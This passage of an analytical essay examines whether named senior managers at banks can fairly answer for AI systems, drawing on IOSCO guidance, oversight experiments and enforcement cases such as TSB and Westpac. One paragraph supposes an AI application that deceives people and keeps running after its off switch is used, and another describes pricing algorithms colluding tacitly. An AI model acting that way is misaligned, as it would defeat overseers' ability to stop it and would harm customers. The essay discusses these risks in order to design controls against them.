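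The closest match on senior managers is guidance from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators. In a June 2020 draft, IOSCO advised regulators to consider requiring firms to designate senior managers responsible for overseeing AI, from development and testing to monitoring and controls. An explanatory note mentioned a kill switch. The final guidance, published in September 2021, kept the recommendation on senior managers and added that a suitably senior and skilled person should approve the first use of a system and any substantial update. Under that guidance, someone at the hypothetical bank would have had to approve the September update. IOSCO's guidance does not bind national regulators.

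Buckley and colleagues welcomed the draft as matching their argument. They may not have influenced it, because IOSCO could draw on the same manager accountability regimes that they did, and their working paper had appeared only four months before the draft. Tang's laboratory responded to IOSCO's consultation in October 2020, but the recommendation was already in the draft by then. In Britain, the PRA was already asking banks in 2018 to make named senior managers responsible for algorithmic trading.

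## Can a manager fairly and effectively answer for an AI system?

Most laws on human oversight of AI concern people who check a system's decisions, whereas Zetzsche and his co-authors mainly want an executive to answer for the whole system. The evidence on these checkers is discouraging, but much of it does not apply to executives.

### Checkers and executives

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Britain loosened its version of this rule in 2025 but kept the right to human intervention, so a refused applicant at the hypothetical bank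 could ask a loan officer to review the decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, override their results and stop them.

Neither article specifies which executive is responsible. Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act’s Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, points out that the Act sets duties for companies but doesn't specify who inside the company must carry them out. A manager accountability regime assigns that responsibility to a particular manager. The head of lending would have to decide whether the model needs a checker, give the checker enough time and find out whether the checking works.

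### How well people check AI

Human oversight of AI often works badly. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which doctors and judges frequently discounted advice from AI, while recruiters who trusted a good system too much screened applicants less well. Other studies found that people can improve an AI system's results, for example when the system explains them clearly.

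Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2021 with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the model's risk rating, and had the final say on whether to recommend investing in each loan. Their final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases and were about three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest gain or loss.

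The researchers then gave customers at two branches advice on ten loans. The customers had €100 to invest in each loan and decided once before the advice and once after it. A lottery determined which customers received the proceeds of a real decision. Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 were told that the advice came from an AI and 42 that it came from a banker working with one. The other 43 received the same advice as the group of 42, without any mention of the AI.

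Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice of a banker working with an AI than that of an AI alone. The effect was clear only for the riskier loans. The researchers estimate that this greater willingness to follow advice raised customers' payoffs by about 45%, since the advice was mostly good. There was no significant difference between customers who knew that the banker had used an AI and those who did not.

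The banker therefore made the advice more persuasive without making it measurably more accurate. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in a human adviser, and did not simply expect better advice. Yang and colleagues warn that this trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable. A human in the loop could then reassure people about a system they should doubt.

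These results are a bigger problem for a rule that relies on checkers than for the proposal, because a named manager can test the checkers too. The head of lending could slip 40 applications that the model had wrongly refused into a loan officer's queue and count how many the officer caught. If the officer caught only three, the head of lending could hardly call the officer's review a reasonable step.

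### Blame without control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and know roughly what it will do. Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning while in use, nobody, including the manufacturer, knows or controls it well enough to be held responsible. He argued that blaming someone anyway would be unjust, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

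In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, in which a person with little control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had rarely practised.

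Zetzsche and his co-authors would assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, to someone who has accepted the job. This answers Matthias well when the harm comes from a careless launch or poor monitoring. A manager can decide whether a system is ready for use without predicting every result, and can fairly answer for that decision. But the proposal does not close the gap when a careful manager could not have prevented the harm, as with the unannounced change in address data at the hypothetical bank. In that case, it seems right that nobody is personally at fault.

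How far Elish's concern applies depends on how much power the manager has. A head of lending who can refuse a model, delay its launch and pay for tests is in a much better position than a pilot with seconds to react. A technology chief who must run a model the chief executive has already promised to investors is closer to the crumple zone.

Giuseppe D'Agostino, of the law firm Bird & Bird, sees a similar mismatch in AI investment services. In an article for Conventus Law, D'Agostino argues that EU law makes the board answer for the service, while IT and operations staff largely control how the AI behaves. D'Agostino proposes that operations staff monitor the model, a business team have the power to reject its results, and risk staff independently challenge both groups. This would give the people who answer for the system more control over it, though a small firm may struggle to staff three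 separate functions.

### Can managers control what supervisors cannot?

If supervisors cannot control AI, senior managers who do not write or run it may not be able to either. Buckley and colleagues reply that firms can already use internal reporting, risk limits, development budgets and pay as controls, and that personal liability gives managers a strong reason to improve them. If the controls still fail, they write, the individual manager and the board remain responsible for the harm.

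The last part of the reply does not help, because punishing people who lack control does not give them any. A better reply is that managers have more access to the AI system than supervisors do. Even without understanding a model's internal workings, the head of lending can delay buying it until the vendor answers questions, and can run it beside the old scorecard for three months before using it to make decisions. A supervisor with thousands of firms to watch cannot do this for each of their models.

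AI agents leave less time to react. In *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*, Loftus, general counsel at the British wealth manager St James's Place, writes that agents work at a pace no human oversight function can match. Loftus thinks legal and compliance staff should assess whether the controls around such systems are sound and whether people intervene at the right points.

Suppose an AI agent makes 200 payments a minute and staff take ten minutes to notice a fault, by which time it has made 2,000 payments. If the manager has capped each payment at £50, the bank can lose at most £100,000 on them. The manager has to do most of the work beforehand, by setting limits and automatic stops. Speed is therefore a bigger problem for someone who checks individual payments than for an executive who decides what the agent may do.

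All this assumes that people can stop the system. In 2020, Zetzsche and colleagues admitted that "the responsibility concept fails" if developers build an application clever enough to deceive people and keep running after they use its off switch. They wanted penalties severe enough to give developers every reason to make this impossible. They also hoped that manager responsibility would make financial firms consider the danger before adopting a system from outside the industry. The 2021 article does not discuss this case.

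Severe penalties are a weak answer, since developers might build such a system without realising it, and many work outside the reach of financial regulators. A bank would do better to keep the switch outside the software, so that its staff can cut off an agent's access to accounts and payments whatever the program does. Staff would still have no reason to use the switch if the system's output had led them to believe that nothing was wrong.

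### Suppliers and shared decisions

Responsibility is also harder to assign when several people make a decision together. The law firm HSF Kramer found this when firms were preparing for the FAR, because the chief operating, financial and technology officers commonly negotiated and signed off a major administration contract jointly. HSF Kramer adds that large technology suppliers usually have more bargaining power than the financial firms that depend on them, and asks whether the law should therefore limit individual accountability.

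The difficulty is real, although HSF Kramer works for the financial industry, which would benefit from such limits. If a bank asks a leading AI developer for details of its training data, the developer may refuse. The manager can still decline to buy the system, but this becomes expensive if every competitor is using it. Direct supervision of suppliers would make the manager's position fairer. At the end of 2025, EU authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers for such oversight, and British regulators can supervise suppliers that HM Treasury designates as critical.

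Sometimes a firm leaves nobody responsible. *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* (Beaton, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Australian bank revised its executives' accountability statements in 2022 and removed the IT operations of one unit, Alliance Bank, from the chief transformation officer's statement. In internal slides, the bank proposed another executive, marked "TBC", but it never updated that person's statement. For a year, no accountable person was responsible for those systems. Around 1,600 accounts had the password "123456", and an attacker got into about 257 customer accounts during that year.

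The unit was primarily responsible for its own technology, and many firms will acquire AI in a similar way, one business unit at a time. Making managers explicitly responsible for AI, as Zetzsche and his co-authors propose, would make such a gap easier to spot.

### Profitable AI and tacit collusion

Managers may understand a system well enough and still not want to stop it. Buckley and colleagues compare AI to the complex financial products that banks sold before 2008. Senior managers struggled to understand the risks of these products and had little incentive to stop a business that raised their pay and reputation. Buckley and colleagues concede that their proposal would not change the profit motive. It would add personal consequences for managers, and review committees would add another source of scrutiny.

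That cost may be too small. Suppose a trading model adds £200,000 to a manager's bonus, and the manager sees a 5% chance that it will lead to a £100,000 fine. The expected cost of the fine is £5,000. Adding a 5% chance of a ban that would cost the manager £3 million in future earnings raises the expected cost to £155,000, which is still less than the bonus. Regulators could make punishment more likely, or firms could hold back the bonus for several years and cancel it if the model fails. The FAR's rules on deferred pay take the second approach.

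Buckley and colleagues treat tacit collusion, in which AI systems keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, as largely the same problem. They discuss three suggestions from the World Economic Forum: limit what AI systems may communicate, require a valid and legal business reason for their decisions, and have people oversee them. They doubt that these measures will always be enough when collusion is very profitable, and rely on personal responsibility where the measures fall short.

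This underestimates the difficulty. Algorithms can learn to keep prices high just from each other's prices, so there may be no communication to limit. "Cutting the price reduced our profit" is also a valid business reason. A diligent manager could run the firm's algorithm against copies of itself to see whether it punishes price cuts. But competitors' algorithms may behave differently, so supervisors would still have to watch the whole market.

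### Too much fear, and too little mutual monitoring

Zetzsche and colleagues also worried in 2020 that if liability became too heavy, only "reckless and unreflective people" would take jobs involving AI. In the 2021 article, they add the risks of losing innovation, efficiency and help against financial crime, and of global rules disadvantaging firms from emerging economies. They propose proportionate penalties, rewards for good conduct and continuing education for managers. For start-ups, they would let the board and key executives meet the general experience requirements as a group, so that some could bring knowledge of AI and others of finance.

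These remedies are sensible but don't address one source of excessive caution. Regulators are much more likely to blame a manager for harm an AI system causes than for harm it could have prevented. Suppose a new model would stop 1,000 more frauds a year but wrongly freeze 50 more accounts. Customers might be better off with it, but a manager who fears an investigation may keep the old one. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice give such a manager limited reassurance.

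Executives who answer only for their own areas may also pay less attention to one another's. Buckley and colleagues accept this, but say collective responsibility could deter people too much. They would combine individual responsibility with some collective core duties. This seems right for AI. A chief risk officer who sees complaints rising about the lending model should have a duty to speak up, even if the model appears only in the head of lending's statement of responsibilities.

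### What happened to managers after technology failures

The proposal relies on managers expecting consequences. The most relevant British case is TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018. The platform failed immediately, disrupting all the bank's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December.

In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. According to Linklaters, this was the first enforcement action for a breach of the SMCR's conduct rules for senior managers. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) covers conduct from 7 March 2016, when the regime began, until the migration.

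The Bank of England lists three failings by Abarca. He did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing its main supplier's ability and capacity, or that TSB got sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready. He also gave too little thought to whether he should investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready. A head of lending who passed on an AI vendor's assurances without testing them would make much the same mistake. The case therefore supports the claim that regulators can judge a manager's diligence even when the technology is complicated.

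The Abarca case is weaker evidence that managers have much to fear. His fine came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of the £48.65 million the regulators fined the bank. Macfarlanes notes that the PRA criticised Abarca's own assurance to the board. The case did not settle whether senior managers could be liable for misconduct by the people below them. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and Macfarlanes expected more fines within two years. HSF Kramer has since written that the regime led to much less action against individuals than people had expected.

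The Australian case is more awkward for Buckley and colleagues, who use it to show how much damage software can do. In November 2019, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime agency, accused the bank Westpac of about 23 million breaches of anti-money laundering law, most of them failures to report international transfers on time. Buckley and colleagues attribute the alleged breaches to a "relatively innocuous looking" piece of the bank's own software. Reuters reported that Westpac agreed to pay a record A$1.3 billion.

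APRA (2019) opened an investigation into Westpac that included the directors' and senior managers' duties under the BEAR. APRA (2021) closed it 15 months later, having found no evidence of a breach, and penalised no individual under the regime. The chief executive and the chairman left the bank after the scandal, according to nestegg, so a Bond University commentary overstates its complaint that not one Westpac executive would be held accountable. The Bond commentary also dates the failures from 2013, five years before the BEAR began, so the regime had little opportunity to prevent them.

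APRA has since disqualified the former chief executive and another director of Xinja, a small online bank that has closed, in a case that did not concern technology (APRA, 2025). *APRA disqualifies former Xinja chair for 6 years* (Barnes, 2026) reports that their bans last eight and ten years, and that the former chair received a six-year ban in May 2026 for failures in 2020. APRA made no finding of dishonesty against the chair, according to Financial Newswire's *Former bank chair disqualified for six years*. Even honest executives therefore have reason to fear for their careers, though the consequences can again take years to arrive.

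In August 2026, APRA brought the first case for a civil penalty under the BEAR or the FAR, over the cyber attack on Bendigo and Adelaide Bank. The bank admitted the breaches and agreed to pay A$8 million. APRA made no public allegations against any individual. Beaton and colleagues think that failures in AI governance could lead to similar cases. None of the cases described here involved an AI system, so the regulators did not have to decide what counts as reasonable steps for a model that nobody fully understands.

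### Whether the regimes change conduct

A regime could improve conduct even if regulators rarely punish anyone. In early 2020, APRA completed a review of how three of Australia's four largest banks had applied the BEAR, and found that individual responsibilities had become clearer and that boards were challenging executives more sharply. This is some evidence against the fear that individual duties weaken mutual monitoring. In Britain, a large majority of the firms the PRA surveyed for its 2020 evaluation said the SMCR had improved individuals' behaviour.

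Both findings come from regulators assessing rules they enforce, and firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor that its rules are working. APRA also left Westpac out of its review because of the investigation, so the review did not cover the large bank with the most prominent technology failure. Clearer responsibilities and tougher questions from the board could plausibly prevent harm, but neither finding shows that customers suffered fewer failures.
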